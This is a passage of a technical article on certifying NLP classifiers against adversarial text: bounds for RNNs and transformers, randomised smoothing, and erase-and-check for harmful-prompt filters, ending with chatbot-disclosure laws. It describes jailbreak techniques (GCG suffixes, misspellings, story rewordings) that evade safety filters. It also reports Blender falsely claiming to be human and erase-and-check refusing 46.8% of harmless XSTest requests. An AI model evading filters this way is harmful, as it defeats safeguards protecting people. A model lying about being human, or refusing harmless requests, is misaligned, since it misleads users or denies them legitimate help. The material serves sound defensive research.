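The comments come from a public competition dataset that labels six kinds of toxicity, such as threats, insults and identity hate. Du and colleagues merged these into one class and balanced it with normal comments, which gave them 13,440 comments for training and 2,560 for testing. They trained a plain recurrent network, which reads a text word by word and updates a list of numbers, the hidden state, after each word. They also trained an LSTM, which has a more elaborate memory. Both networks had only 32 numbers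 in the hidden state and received each word as a GloVe vector with 100 coordinates.

The specification lets one word's vector move by up to ε in each coordinate while the other words stay fixed. For each word in a comment, the verifier searches for the largest ε at which it can prove that the class does not change. The smallest of these values is the comment's certified radius.

Du and colleagues compared their method with *POPQORN* (Ko, Lyu and colleagues, 2019), which computed the first guaranteed radii for recurrent networks. *POPQORN* appeared a few months before the certificates for word substitutions, but its guarantees apply to vectors rather than words. The table shows the average certified radius over 1,000 correctly classified test examples, followed by the running time.

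| Data and network | Accuracy | POPQORN | Cert-RNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments, plain | 90% | 0.0190 / 34.5 h | 0.0332 / 1.6 h |
| Toxic comments, LSTM | 93% | not run | 0.0117 / 65.1 h |
| Film reviews, plain | 76% | 0.0091 / 22.4 h | 0.0207 / 0.7 h |
| Film reviews, LSTM | 82% | not run | 0.0080 / 41.1 h |
| Malicious web addresses, plain | 94% | 0.0282 / 48.7 h | 0.0361 / 4.1 h |
| Malicious web addresses, LSTM | 98% | not run | 0.0097 / 164.2 h |

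The times must be totals for all 1,000 examples, because at 65 hours per comment the toxic-comment LSTM would have taken more than seven years. POPQORN took over 24 hours for a single word in these LSTMs, so Du and colleagues did not run it in full.

The LSTMs are more accurate than the plain networks but have much smaller radii. The bounds may be looser for LSTMs, as Du and colleagues suspect, so the smaller radii don't show that LSTMs are easier to fool.

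### What a radius says about toxicity

Du and colleagues describe their specification as a worst case, in which the attacker can alter the vectors directly. But a commenter can only replace one piece of text with another, and that may move the vector much farther than ε.

The experiment's set-up suggests that the certified regions are nearly empty of other words' vectors. Words missing from GloVe's vocabulary received random vectors with coordinates between −0.1 and 0.1. The chance that two of these vectors lie within 0.0332 of each other in all 100 coordinates is less than 1 in 10⁵¹. GloVe's own vectors for common words are usually spread more widely.

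This is a serious limitation for a toxicity filter, because people disguise abusive words to evade it. The spelling "st*pid", for example, is probably not in the vocabulary. The classifier then receives a random vector unrelated to the one for "stupid", and the certificate for the original comment does not apply.

If no other word lies within the radius, the certificate covers only the original comment, which one ordinary run of the classifier could have checked. A larger radius covers more comments only if it reaches another word. Robust training with interval bounds raised the plain network's average radius on toxic comments from 0.0332 to 0.0428, and training with Cert-RNN's own bounds raised it to 0.0436. The network became less sensitive to small changes in its vectors, but the proofs may not have covered any additional comments.

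Du and colleagues also use the radii to find which words a verdict depends on. One comment begins "this is a stupid idea" and goes on to complain about junk on a good page. The word with the smallest radius is "stupid", at 0.0178, but "this" is almost as low at 0.0183, while "junk" has 0.0334 and the final "page" has 0.0564. The radii mostly grow towards the end of the comment. One likely reason is that the bounds loosen at each step of the network, and a change to an early word passes through more steps. The radii therefore reflect a word's position as well as its importance.

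None of this is a fault in the bounding method. It could also start from a box around a word's real substitutes, as in the 2019 work on synonyms, provided the bounds stay tight over a region that large.

### Why recurrent networks are hard to bound

A plain recurrent network applies tanh, an S-shaped function that squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1. A verifier can trap this curve between two straight lines, much as it does with a ReLU. An LSTM also has gates, which control how much of the memory to keep, add or pass on. At each word, it computes

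new c = σ(f) × c + σ(i) × tanh(g)
new h = σ(o) × tanh(new c)

where c is the memory, h is the hidden state, and f, i, o and g are weighted sums of the current word's vector and the previous h. The sigmoid function σ squeezes numbers into the range from 0 to 1.

When the word's vector is uncertain, both factors in these products can be uncertain. The product of two variables is a curved surface, so the verifier has to enclose it between planes. POPQORN searches for suitable planes by gradient descent, the method of repeated small improvements also used to train networks. On a server with 16 graphics processors, Ko and colleagues certified 1,000 examples in about four hours for LSTMs that read four inputs in sequence and a day for those that read fourteen. *Scalable Polyhedral Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2020) found planes by sampling and linear programming instead, which made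 it possible to certify realistic speech classifiers.

Loose planes at one step widen the ranges at the next, which makes the planes there looser still. The effect appears in POPQORN's results for an LSTM that read handwritten digits in slices. With four slices, the average certified radius was 0.0202, and an attack found mistakes at an average distance of 0.2546, about 13 times as far. With fourteen slices, the figures were 0.0099 and 0.3148, about 32 times as far. The true safe distance lies between the certified radius and the attack distance, so the guarantee becomes less informative as the input gets longer.

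### Zonotopes

Cert-RNN limits this loss by recording how the uncertain values depend on each other. It does this with zonotopes, which, according to *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021), came from research on systems that mix discrete and continuous behaviour and were first applied to neural networks in 2018. In a zonotope, every value has the form

z = α₀ + α₁e₁ + α₂e₂ + … + αₙeₙ

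where each e is an unknown number between −1 and 1. The α's are fixed and differ from value to value, but all values share the same e's. When the same e appears in two values, the zonotope has recorded a connection between them.

Suppose that two values in a network are

a = 2 + e and b = 2 − e.

If a = 2 + e and b = 2 − e, with e between −1 and 1, then a and b each lie between 1 and 3. Intervals keep only these ranges, so they allow a + b to be anything from 2 to 6. A zonotope also keeps the shared dependence on e, so the e terms cancel and a + b is exactly 4.

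The product is harder. Its true value is (2 + e)(2 − e) = 4 − e², which lies between 3 and 4, while intervals give 1 to 9. The term e² does not fit the zonotope's form, so the verifier needs an approximation. The coarser version of Cert-RNN uses two parallel planes, which here are

2a + 2b − 5 ≤ ab ≤ 2a + 2b − 3.

These hold for all a and b between 1 and 3. Substituting a + b = 4 gives a range from 3 to 5, which the zonotope stores as 4 + e′, where the new unknown e′ accounts for the approximation error.

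A zonotope represents weighted sums exactly, but every tanh, sigmoid or product adds a new unknown. The coarse version of Cert-RNN bounds σ(x), tanh(y) and their product separately, which adds three unknowns. The full version bounds σ(x)tanh(y) directly, between planes given by formulas for nine cases that depend on the signs of x and y. For an LSTM that reads a digit in seven slices, the full version raised the average radius from 0.0031 to 0.0056 and the running time from 21 to 91 minutes. The formulas let Cert-RNN avoid POPQORN's search for planes, which took 25 hours on the same network.

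Errors still accumulate with zonotopes. The average radius for LSTMs with 32 units fell from 0.0187 with one slice to 0.0056 with seven. The radius also shrinks when more of the input may change. For a plain network with 64 units and fourteen slices, it was 0.0166 when one slice could change and 0.0074 when all could. *RNN-Guard* (2023) later developed zonotope certificates for attacks that change every part of the input.

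### Bounding attention

Transformers have largely replaced recurrent networks in language processing. They read all the words of a text together, and their attention layers mix information between words. Each word i receives three vectors: a query qᵢ, a key kᵢ and a value vᵢ. The layer then

- computes a score for every pair of words, sᵢⱼ = qᵢ·kⱼ/√d, where d is the length of the key vector,
- turns each word's scores into shares that add up to 1, using softmax, and
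- gives each word the average of all the value vectors, weighted by its shares.

If some words are uncertain, the attention scores contain products of uncertain numbers, softmax divides uncertain numbers, and the last step multiplies the results by uncertain values. A change in one word can also affect every position in the next layer.

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness Verification for Transformers*, developed the first verifier for transformers by extending the linear relaxation of CROWN. For a product of x and y, with lower limits l and upper limits u, they use the planes

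l_y·x + l_x·y − l_x·l_y ≤ xy ≤ u_y·x + l_x·y − l_x·u_y.

The formulas give the planes directly, so the verifier doesn't need POPQORN's search. For softmax, the verifier treats division as multiplication by a reciprocal, and bounds the exponential and the reciprocal with straight lines.

CROWN works backwards from the output, which takes a lot of computation in attention layers because the verifier has to track how each position depends on all the others. Shi and colleagues therefore work forwards through the attention layers, writing the bounds on each value as linear functions of the altered word vectors alone. They keep the tighter backward method for the other layers. This reduces the computation in the backward part by a factor equal to the number of words. The bounds stay about as tight, and are much tighter than interval bounds.

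Softmax shows why plain intervals do so badly. Let a and b now be the exponentials of two words' scores, each between 1 and 3. The second word's share is b/(a + b). Interval arithmetic divides a number between 1 and 3 by one between 2 and 6, so it allows a share of up to 150%, although the true maximum is 75%. The share can also be written as 1/(1 + a/b), and a/b depends only on the difference between the two scores. In a zonotope, any uncertainty that affects both scores equally cancels in that difference.

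In 2021, Bonaert and colleagues applied zonotopes to transformers in a verifier called DeepT. An ordinary zonotope represents an ε-cube exactly, because each coordinate varies independently. Some specifications instead limit the straight-line distance from the original vector, so the permitted set is a ball. In 100 dimensions, the smallest cube around a ball has corners ten times as far from the centre as the ball's surface, so the cube contains many vectors that the specification excludes. DeepT's "multi-norm" zonotopes can also limit a group of unknowns jointly, so they can represent the ball itself. According to *A Survey of Adversarial Defences and Robustness in NLP* (2022), DeepT certified radii 28 times as large as existing methods did and worked well on longer sentences.

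### Transformer verification in 2026

Recent work has tightened the bounds further, but the networks remain small. Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, start from the fact that the upper plane of Shi and colleagues has a mirror image that is equally valid. In the example with a = 2 + e and b = 2 − e, the two planes are

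ab ≤ 3a + b − 3 = 5 + 2e
ab ≤ a + 3b − 3 = 5 − 2e.

Each plane gives an upper limit of 7 for the product. Any weighted average of the two planes is also a valid bound. With equal weights, the e's cancel and the upper limit falls to 5, while the true maximum is 4. The new method, BuFFeT, either picks one of the planes by a simple rule or searches for the best weights with the same kind of optimiser that trains neural networks. Every weight it tries gives a sound bound, so the search can stop as soon as one of them completes the proof.

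Liu and colleagues tested BuFFeT on transformers with one to six layers and on TinyBERT, a compact four-layer language model. The networks classified film reviews from SST and business reviews from Yelp as positive or negative, with about 81% to 83% accuracy on SST and 91% on Yelp. One word's vector could change, and ε limited the sum of the changes to its coordinates. With one layer, BuFFeT did about as well as the method of Shi and colleagues. It certified radii up to 3.6 times as large with six layers, and up to about 2.7 times as large with TinyBERT. The table gives the average time in seconds to find the largest radius for a task on SST, using two graphics processors.

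| Network | Shi and colleagues | BuFFeT, simple rule | BuFFeT, search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 layer | 0.06 | 0.09 | 5.77 |
| 2 layers | 0.17 | 0.26 | 14.70 |
| 3 layers | 1.05 | 1.76 | 101.72 |
| 6 layers | 11.38 | 12.57 | 973.50 |
| TinyBERT, 4 layers | 4.30 | 5.27 | 281.07 |

Liu and colleagues compared BuFFeT only with the 2020 method, so these results do not show whether BuFFeT is tighter than DeepT. They concede that the region around a word's vector may contain few meaningful words, and they suggest combining their verifier with the boxes that Casadio and colleagues draw around real sentences.

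*Vertex-Softmax* (Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi, 2026) gives an exact solution to one part of the softmax problem. It considers a verifier that knows only a separate range for each score and needs the lowest possible softmax-weighted average of some fixed values. The paper proves that the minimum always occurs with every score at one end of its range, the upper limit for the words with the smallest values and the lower limit for the rest. For K words, sorting the values leaves only K + 1 combinations to check, instead of 2ᴷ.

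They also prove that no method can obtain a better bound from the separate ranges alone, so any further improvement requires information about how the scores depend on each other or on the values. On a small network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, the exact solution raised the share of images certified at one setting from 20.3% to 77.8%. But on synthetic attention problems, the certified share fell from 18% with four tokens to 0.7% with sixteen, and to zero with thirty-two or more. The toxic comments in the test set of Du and colleagues average 34 words.

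Depth also makes verification harder. In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), a verifier passed a type of zonotope through a synthetic four-layer transformer one layer at a time. With ε at 0.005, it certified 12.5% of the queries about layer 2 and none about layer 3. With ε at 0.01, it certified none about either layer. Approximating all the earlier layers in one step recovered the certificates, but this method estimates the approximation error from 30 sampled points. These can miss the worst case, so the result is weaker than a proof.

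Exact methods avoid the approximation error, but according to Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi they do not scale to ordinary softmax attention. Liu and colleagues say transformer verification is still at a very early stage. Judging by its dimensions, their six-layer network has about 9.4 million weights, not counting the word vectors, compared with about a hundred million in BERT. They also simplified the one- to six-layer networks by leaving out the part of normalisation that divides each vector by its standard deviation. Current language models have billions of weights, which helps explain why the proofs about toxicity guardrails for chatbots cover only the last layer.

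## Certificates for large models by sampling or erasing words

The verifiers described so far bound the values at every layer of a network, and these bounds loosen as the network gets deeper. Another approach treats the network as a black box. A program runs the classifier on many altered copies of a text and combines the answers by a fixed rule. The proof concerns only this rule, so the network can have any size or design. However, the guarantee applies only to the whole procedure, and the classifier inside it may be as easy to fool as before.

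Randomised smoothing classifies a text by taking a vote among the classifier's predictions on randomly altered copies of it. Erase-and-check, a method for filters that detect harmful requests, flags a request if the filter classifies any shortened copy of it as harmful.

### A vote among masked copies

The simplest guarantee comes from masking. Zeng, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Certified Robustness to Text Adversarial Attacks by Randomized [MASK]*, introduced RanMASK, which makes many copies of a text. In each copy, it keeps k of the n words, chosen at random, and replaces the rest with a blank marker. The classifier labels every copy, and the most common label becomes the prediction. Large models such as BERT handle the gaps fairly well because they learned language partly by guessing masked words.

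Suppose an attacker replaces r of the n words. Pair each masked copy of the original with the copy of the altered text that keeps the same positions. If the kept positions include none of the altered words, the two copies are identical and get the same label. Only the remaining pairs can differ. There are C(n, k) ways to choose k positions out of n, and C(n − r, k) of them avoid every altered word, so the share of votes for any class can change by at most

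1 − C(n − r, k)/C(n, k).

For a 20-word text with four words kept and two possible classes, the right class must have more than half the votes left after the largest possible shift:

| Altered words | Largest shift | Share of votes needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | above 0.70 |
| 2 | 0.37 | above 0.87 |
| 3 | 0.51 | above 1.01, so impossible |

The argument holds whatever the attacker writes in place of the original words, so it covers synonyms, misspellings and nonsense without a list of substitutes.

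Keeping fewer words strengthens the guarantee. If one word in 20 is kept, the shift is r/20, and a unanimous vote would withstand nine altered words. But the classifier would have to label each copy from a single word. When Zeng and colleagues masked 90% of the words, their classifier still identified the topic of 91.1% of AG News items. They could not train a usable classifier at that rate on the film-review sentences of SST-2, because a review's sentiment often depends on one or two words.

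### Confidence and cost

A 200-word text has about 10²⁷ ways to keep 20 words, so the program has to estimate the vote from a sample. Suppose 90 of 100 copies vote for the right class. A standard formula, the Clopper–Pearson bound, gives a lower limit of 0.84 on the true share at 95% confidence. In the example above, this certifies one altered word but not two. If 900 of 1,000 copies vote for the right class, the limit rises to 0.88, which is enough for two.

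Sampling therefore makes the guarantee probabilistic. If the lower limit is correct, no permitted change can alter the result of the full vote. But the limit can be wrong up to 5% of the time, so a developer who certifies 1,000 texts should expect up to about 50 false certificates. Interval bounds do not have this risk. The deployed system also votes on a sample, so its answer can occasionally differ from that of the full vote, mainly when the vote is close.

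Sampling takes a lot of computation. Zeng and colleagues used 1,000 copies to choose a label and another 5,000 to certify it, and each copy requires a full run of a large model. A developer can compute the certificates once, during testing, but the deployed system must still take a vote on every message. In *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models*, Seferis, Wu and colleagues (2025) conclude that a hundredth or even a thousandth of the usual number of samples is enough, with little loss in the guarantee.

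### How far to trust the RanMASK figures

Zeng and colleagues report that more than half of the AG News items keep their label under any change to five words, and that more than half of the SST-2 sentences keep theirs under any change to two. Both figures are probably too high.

One reason is that the formula leaves out votes the right class cannot lose. Some of the copies that contain an altered word had already voted for the wrong class, so Zeng and colleagues multiply the largest shift by β, the share of the affected copies that had voted for the right class. This is valid if β is known for the words the attacker chooses. In the experiments, they instead used the right class's share of votes in the whole sample, which is roughly accurate for randomly chosen words but not for the worst choice.

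In the 20-word example, suppose the right class has 65% of the votes, including those from every copy that contains the word "superb". With the discount, the estimated shift for one altered word is 0.65 × 0.20 = 0.13, which leaves 52%, enough for a certificate. But an attacker who replaces "superb" can cut the share by the full 20 points, to 45%. Without the discount, the guarantee is strict, and this text correctly gets no certificate.

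The published counts also seem to be one word too high. With 20% of the words masked, any given word remains in about 80% of the copies, so the formula cannot certify a change to even one word, with or without the discount. Yet the reported SST-2 median at that rate is one certified word. The printed certification procedure raises the number of altered words until the test fails, then returns the number at which it failed. If the experiments used this procedure, the medians should be four words on AG News and one on SST-2. In *CERT-ED*, Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2024) later ran RanMASK on AG News with 80% masking and got a median of two words, where Zeng and colleagues had reported three.

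The RanMASK paper contains another example of an attack that misses a weakness, as HotFlip did in the 2019 experiments. Here, voting mostly hid the weakness from an attack called TextFooler, which replaces words one at a time and looks for small drops in the classifier's score. When the vote stays near 100%, the attack has no such drops to guide it. With only 5% of words masked, which certifies nothing, RanMASK kept 68.6% accuracy on AG News under this attack when it counted votes, but only 13.2% when it averaged the classifier's scores.

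### Random synonyms

The first certificates for a model as large as BERT covered synonym substitutions. *SAFER* (Ye, Gong and Liu, 2020) makes each copy of the text by replacing every word with a random choice from a list of similar words. If an attacker swaps "great" for "good", the copies draw from the list for "good" instead. If the two lists share 99 of their 100 words, 99% of the draws could have come from the original list, so the swap can shift the vote by at most one percentage point.

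If the attacker may change every word, the shift is at most 1 minus the product of the overlaps. For ten words with 99% overlap, this bound is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 0.10. With 90% overlap, the bound is 0.65, and no certificate is possible. The method therefore works only if the lists barely change from one synonym to the next.

Ye and colleagues build such lists by linking words through chains of synonyms. All the words in a small linked group share one list, so swapping one for another doesn't change the list. In a large group, each word's list contains its 100 nearest members. This is a milder version of a shortcut that Jia and colleagues tried and dropped, in which one chain connected "good" to "terrible".

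On IMDB, with every word open to substitution, SAFER certified 81.2% of reviews with a convolutional network, compared with 79.7% and 78.7% for the two interval methods from 2019. With BERT, which the interval methods could not handle, SAFER reached 87.4%. Ordinary BERT classified 91% of the unaltered reviews correctly but only 20.1% under attack. On Amazon reviews, SAFER's certified accuracy was 24.9%, compared with 14.0% for the better interval method.

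The length of the lists matters in both directions. With the convolutional network on IMDB, Ye and colleagues found:

| Words per list | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 88.5% | 65.6% |
| 100 | 88.1% | 81.2% |
| 1,000 | 67.5% | 65.1% |

Short lists of substitutes overlap too little, and long ones replace so many words with poor substitutes that the text loses its meaning. As with the 2019 certificates, the guarantee covers only the substitutes on the developer's lists. Zeng and colleagues object that a real attacker can use synonyms outside those lists or misspell a word.

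### Insertions and deletions

Certificates that cover only word replacements are easy to get around. Huang, Marchant and colleagues point out that inserting a single word is enough, because the certificates don't apply to text that differs in length from the original.

Zhang, Hong and colleagues (2023), in *Text-CRS*, tried to cover four operations: reordering, inserting and deleting words, and replacing them with synonyms. They used a different kind of randomness for each. For example, the program shuffles the words for reordering, and for insertions it also adds random noise to the word vectors. They took 100,000 samples per text, for 99.9% confidence. The table shows certified accuracy for BERT at the lowest noise level, on 500 texts from each dataset.

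| Data | Ordinary BERT, unaltered text | Synonyms | Reordering | Insertion | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 93.7% | 92.8% | 95.6% | 93.6% | 94.6% |
| Amazon | 94.4% | 93.6% | 94.8% | 94.4% | 93.8% |
| IMDB | 91.5% | 89.6% | 92.2% | 90.8% | 91.4% |

These figures look almost too good, and they probably show little about robustness to insertions and deletions. They seem to count every text with a certificate of any size, and certified accuracy falls as the required size grows. Huang, Marchant and colleagues calculate that the certificates do not cover even one arbitrary edit once a text is longer than two words, apparently because Text-CRS measures how far words move. Inserting a word at the start of an n-word text counts as 2(n − 1) places of movement in total, while the certificate never covers more than n.

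*CERT-ED* handles all edits with one operation, deleting each word at random with probability p. If an attacker inserts a word, the program deletes it from a fraction p of the copies, and those copies follow the same distribution as copies of the original. Similar reasoning applies to replaced or missing words. After r edits, the vote can shift by at most 1 − pʳ, so in a two-class vote the winning class's share must exceed 1.5 − pʳ to certify the result. With p = 0.9, even a unanimous vote certifies at most six edits.

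Huang, Marchant and colleagues tested this with RoBERTa, a variant of BERT, using 1,000 copies to choose the label and 4,000 to compute the certificate at 95% confidence. The last column is calculated from the formula.

| Data | Average words | Deleted | Accuracy without and with smoothing | Median certified edits | Most possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 38 | 80% | 94.8% / 93.3% | 2 | 3 |
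| IMDB | 231 | 90% | 93.5% / 88.3% | 2 | 6 |
| Spam emails | 228 | 90% | 98.0% / 97.8% | 6 | 6 |
| Unreliable news (LUN) | 270 | 90% | 99.2% / 98.3% | 6 | 6 |
| Unreliable news (SatNews) | 385 | 95% | 94.2% / 92.1% | 8 | 13 |

The spam result is the most useful of these because spammers have a reason to evade the filter, and the filter loses almost no accuracy even though it uses only about 23 words of a typical email at a time. The signs of spam and unreliable news are apparently spread throughout a text. The sentiment of a film review depends more on single words, which explains the larger loss of accuracy and the smaller certificates on IMDB.

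Because long texts can still be classified after more deletion, *AdaptDel* raises the deletion rate with text length. Across four datasets, this increased the average number of certified edits by more than 50% over earlier methods and reduced ordinary accuracy by at most 2%.

Researchers are now applying smoothing to language models that write answers. *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) describes a version that randomly removes parts of the user's message but leaves the developer's instructions intact. A generated answer is not a class, so Seferis and colleagues use a second classifier to label the answer, for instance as harmful or harmless, and certify that label. Their guarantee requires a known limit on how often the second classifier is wrong.

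### Erase-and-check

Adding a string of apparent nonsense to a harmful request can sometimes get a language model to answer it. An automated attack called GCG finds such strings by using the model's gradients to choose each token. GCG also works against filters that detect harmful prompts. In *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023) trained DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, as such a filter. It detected all the unaltered harmful prompts in their test, but none after GCG added 12 tokens to each.

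Their remedy, erase-and-check, runs the filter on the prompt as it arrived, then with the last token erased, then with the last two erased, and so on up to d tokens. If the filter flags any of these versions, the procedure flags the prompt. The proof takes two lines:

1. Suppose the filter flags a harmful prompt P, and an attacker adds at most d tokens to the end of it.
2. One of the shortened versions has exactly those tokens erased, so it is P, and the procedure raises an alarm.

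The result holds for every possible suffix of up to d tokens and requires no voting or sampling. The procedure is certain to catch an altered prompt whenever the filter catches the original, so the certified rate equals the filter's detection rate on unaltered harmful prompts and can be measured without running an attack.

For DistilBERT, this rate was 100% on 120 test prompts from AdvBench, a collection of harmful requests. When Kumar and colleagues used Llama 2, a general language model, as the filter instead, the rate was 92% on all 520 prompts. Llama 2's answers vary from run to run, so the 92% is an average over 60,000 trials.

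The theorem guarantees only that the procedure does at least as well as the filter, and the filter's accuracy was measured on test prompts, not proven. A filter that misses about 2.5% of harmful prompts could still get a perfect score on 120 of them. The test prompts also came from the same collection as the harmful prompts used for training, so the filter may do worse on harmful requests of other kinds.

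### False alarms and the number of checks

A filter that flagged everything would have a certified rate of 100%, so the rate means little without the number of false alarms. Erasing makes false alarms more likely because the filter checks every shortened version and could wrongly flag any of them. For example, the harmless question "How do I kill the lights?" becomes "How do I kill" when the program erases the last two words.

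This caused few problems in Kumar and colleagues' experiments. Both filters passed at least 97% of harmless prompts with up to 30 tokens erased from the end. DistilBERT did slightly better, partly because its training included shortened harmless prompts labelled as safe. But ChatGPT wrote the harmless prompts, and none were designed to mislead a filter.

Erase-and-check did much worse on a harder test, XSTest, which includes harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. In *SoK* (2026), a comparison of defences for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the system refused 46.8% of these harmless requests with erase-and-check, compared with 8.0% without any defence. In a separate test with nine kinds of attack on AdvBench prompts, the attacks still succeeded 21% of the time on average, and the most successful one 46% of the time. These results are consistent with the theorem, which doesn't cover harmful requests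 that the filter misses in their original form or attacks that do more than add a few tokens.

An attacker can also put the extra tokens somewhere other than the end. Kumar and colleagues cover an insertion, meaning one block of tokens anywhere in the prompt, by erasing every possible block. For an infusion, in which the added tokens are scattered, the program has to erase every possible combination of tokens. The proof stays the same, but the number of checks grows quickly. For an input of 30 tokens, including the added ones, it is:

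| Added tokens | Checks for up to 6 tokens | Checks for up to 20 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Suffix | 7 | 21 |
| Insertion | 166 | 411 |
| Infusion | 768,212 | about 1.05 billion |

More checks also mean more false alarms. If the filter wrongly flagged one version in a thousand, independently, 21 checks would give a false alarm for 2% of harmless prompts and 411 checks for 34%. But real mistakes are not independent, because the versions are so similar. DistilBERT still passed 98.3% of harmless prompts when checking for insertions of up to 30 tokens, at 0.3 seconds per prompt. Infusions were the main obstacle because the average time rose from 0.32 seconds for two tokens to 4.59 for four and 28.11 for six, on a fast graphics processor.

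Faster variants lack the guarantee. One checks a random 30% of the shortened versions, and it caught more than 90% of GCG's suffixes in under 0.03 seconds. Another repeatedly erases the token whose removal most increases the filter's harmfulness score, up to nine times, and it caught more than 94%.

The certificate covers only attacks that make a harmful prompt look harmless. Kumar and colleagues argue that no user would want to make a harmless prompt look harmful. That is reasonable for people typing their own questions, but less so when a chatbot reads web pages or documents, because someone else could plant text in them to make it refuse.

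### Rewording

Neither method covers paraphrases. "Is it safe to take these painkillers with a glass of wine?" and "Can I drink on ibuprofen?" share no words, so turning one into the other takes at least 12 edits. The *CERT-ED* certificates for much longer texts cover two to eight edits. Short questions are especially hard to certify because so few words remain after deletion. At the 80% deletion rate used for AG News, a 12-word question keeps between two and three words on average, and even a unanimous vote would certify only three edits.

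Certificates that count edits also cover some changes that they should not. Inserting "not" is one edit and can reverse the meaning of a short review, yet a certificate for one edit guarantees that the label stays the same. *AdaptDel* acknowledges that edit distance is only a "syntactic surrogate" for similarity of meaning. Zhang, Hong and colleagues exclude attacks that paraphrase whole sentences, arguing that these rarely preserve the meaning. But word-level attacks often fail to preserve it too. When the team asked ChatGPT to compare successful attack texts with the originals, it judged only 73% to be similar in meaning.

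Erase-and-check can undo additions but not replacements. Its guarantee does not cover changing even one letter of a harmful word, because erasing tokens does not restore the original spelling. It also does not cover a harmful request rewritten as a scene in a story. *Breaking the Assumptions* (Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy, 2026) explains that the theorem applies only when the attack is contained in a removable piece of text, and a reworded request has no such piece.

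## Questions about whether a chatbot is human

Certificates based on edit counts do not cover a question rephrased in new words. To cover some rewordings, Casadio and colleagues represented whole sentences as vectors. They drew a box around the vectors of a sentence and several of its rewordings, then tried to prove that a small classifier gives the same answer everywhere in the box. One of their two subjects was the question "Are you a robot?" Ideally, the classifier would recognise this question however a person phrases it, so that the chatbot could give a fixed, truthful reply.

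### What the law requires

Researchers want to verify that chatbots recognise questions about whether they are human, partly for legal reasons. Casadio, Arnaboldi and colleagues (2023) argue in *ANTONIO* that new disclosure laws will require chatbots to recognise these questions with 100% accuracy, but the laws that have since come into force require less.

California's bot law, *Business and Professions Code section 17941* (Public.Law), has applied since July 2019. It forbids using a bot online to mislead someone in California about its artificial identity in order to deceive them into a purchase or influence their vote. Anyone who clearly discloses the bot is not liable. A notice at the start of the conversation should therefore be enough, and the section imposes no duty to answer questions.

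A later bill, AB 410, would have required bots to answer questions about their identity truthfully, according to an analysis by the California Legislature. The bill stalled in committee in August 2025, according to CalMatters' record.

California did adopt a narrower law on 28 September 2026. GovBuddy's *AB 1609* (2026) gives the text, which bars businesses with more than $500 million in annual revenue from representing a customer service chatbot as human. They must also disclose that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person would probably take it for a human. The penalty is up to $5,000 for a first violation and $10,000 for each later one. The law sets no starting date, so it should take effect on 1 January 2027.

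In the European Union, Article 50 of the AI Act requires providers to make sure people know they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious. It has applied since 2 August 2026. Amendments that came into force a few days earlier postponed other parts of the Act but, according to Morgan Lewis' *EU AI Act's Transparency Rules* (2026), deferred only certain duties under Article 50. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to the business federation FEDIL.

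A visible notice does much to satisfy all these rules. The remaining risk is that the chatbot claims to be human when someone asks, which AB 1609 would probably forbid even if a notice appeared above the conversation.

When researchers began to study this problem, chatbots did sometimes claim to be human. Gros, Li and Yu (2021), in *The R-U-A-Robot Dataset*, asked several systems in 100 different ways whether they were human. Blender, a research chatbot trained on human conversations, claimed to be human 70 times. When its instructions told it that it was a chatbot, it still claimed to be human 28 times and contradicted itself within a single answer 25 times. Amazon Alexa confirmed that it was not human 15 times and Google Assistant 35 times. Otherwise, they mostly failed to understand the question or dodged it, and they almost never claimed to be human. All these systems are now long out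 of date.

### A dataset of ways to ask

Gros and colleagues collected 6,800 sentences so that developers could train a classifier to detect when a user asks whether a chatbot is human. The 2,720 positive examples are sentences to which the system should reply by clearly saying that it is not human. Another 3,400 are negative examples, and for the remaining 680 it is unclear whether such a reply would be appropriate. Casadio and colleagues merged the ambiguous sentences into the positive class because an unnecessary disclosure does little harm, which gave them two classes of 3,400 sentences each.

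The positive examples come from a grammar, a set of rules for assembling sentences from parts. In a toy version, a sentence starts with "are you a" or "am i talking to a" and ends with "robot", "chatbot", "computer", "human", "person" or "real person", giving 12 questions. The full grammar has more than 150 rules and can produce over 100,000 strings, many differing only by a small misspelling. Gros and colleagues wrote the first version by hand and extended it with about 390 suggestions from 34 people.

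Many negative examples, such as "do you like robots?" and "are you a doctor?", are deliberately similar to the positive ones. Otherwise a classifier could score well by looking for the word "robot" or the phrase "are you a".

The border between the classes is partly a matter of judgement. "Are you a nice person?" is positive, but "Are you a nice robot?" is ambiguous because the user may already know the system is a robot and be asking whether it is nice. "Do you have feelings?" is negative because saying that the system is a machine would not answer it. The labelling guide covers more than 35 such categories, and Gros and colleagues accept that people could reasonably disagree about them.

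The grammar is a formal specification written in terms of text, like the synonym lists in earlier work. Gros and colleagues tested its coverage by asking 31 people for new sentences. A classifier that accepted only what the grammar could produce recognised 47.6% of the positive sentences, while BERT, trained on the dataset, recognised 93.7%. A proof about all 100,000 strings would therefore have missed more than half of the ways in which these people asked the question. BERT, however, offered no guarantee and missed some simple cases, such as "r u an machine".

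### From a question to a box

The software that Casadio and colleagues built, also called ANTONIO, starts by altering each sentence. It may insert, delete, swap or repeat letters, or replace a letter with its neighbour on the keyboard, so "Are you a robot?" may become "Are you a ronot?" These changes leave the first and last letters of a word alone. The software may also delete or repeat a word, change the word order, or change a verb's tense, number or polarity. One result is "Can u tell me if you are chatbot a?" Later experiments added paraphrases from Vicuna, a language model released in 2023.

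A sentence encoder then turns each version into a vector. Casadio and colleagues used a compact version of Sentence-BERT that returns 384 numbers. The encoder is frozen, meaning its weights stay the same while the classifier learns.

Boxes in 384 dimensions are hard to verify, so ANTONIO shortens the vectors to 30 numbers with principal component analysis. This standard method keeps the directions in which a set of vectors varies most and discards the rest. The classifier cannot distinguish two sentences whose vectors differ only in the discarded directions.

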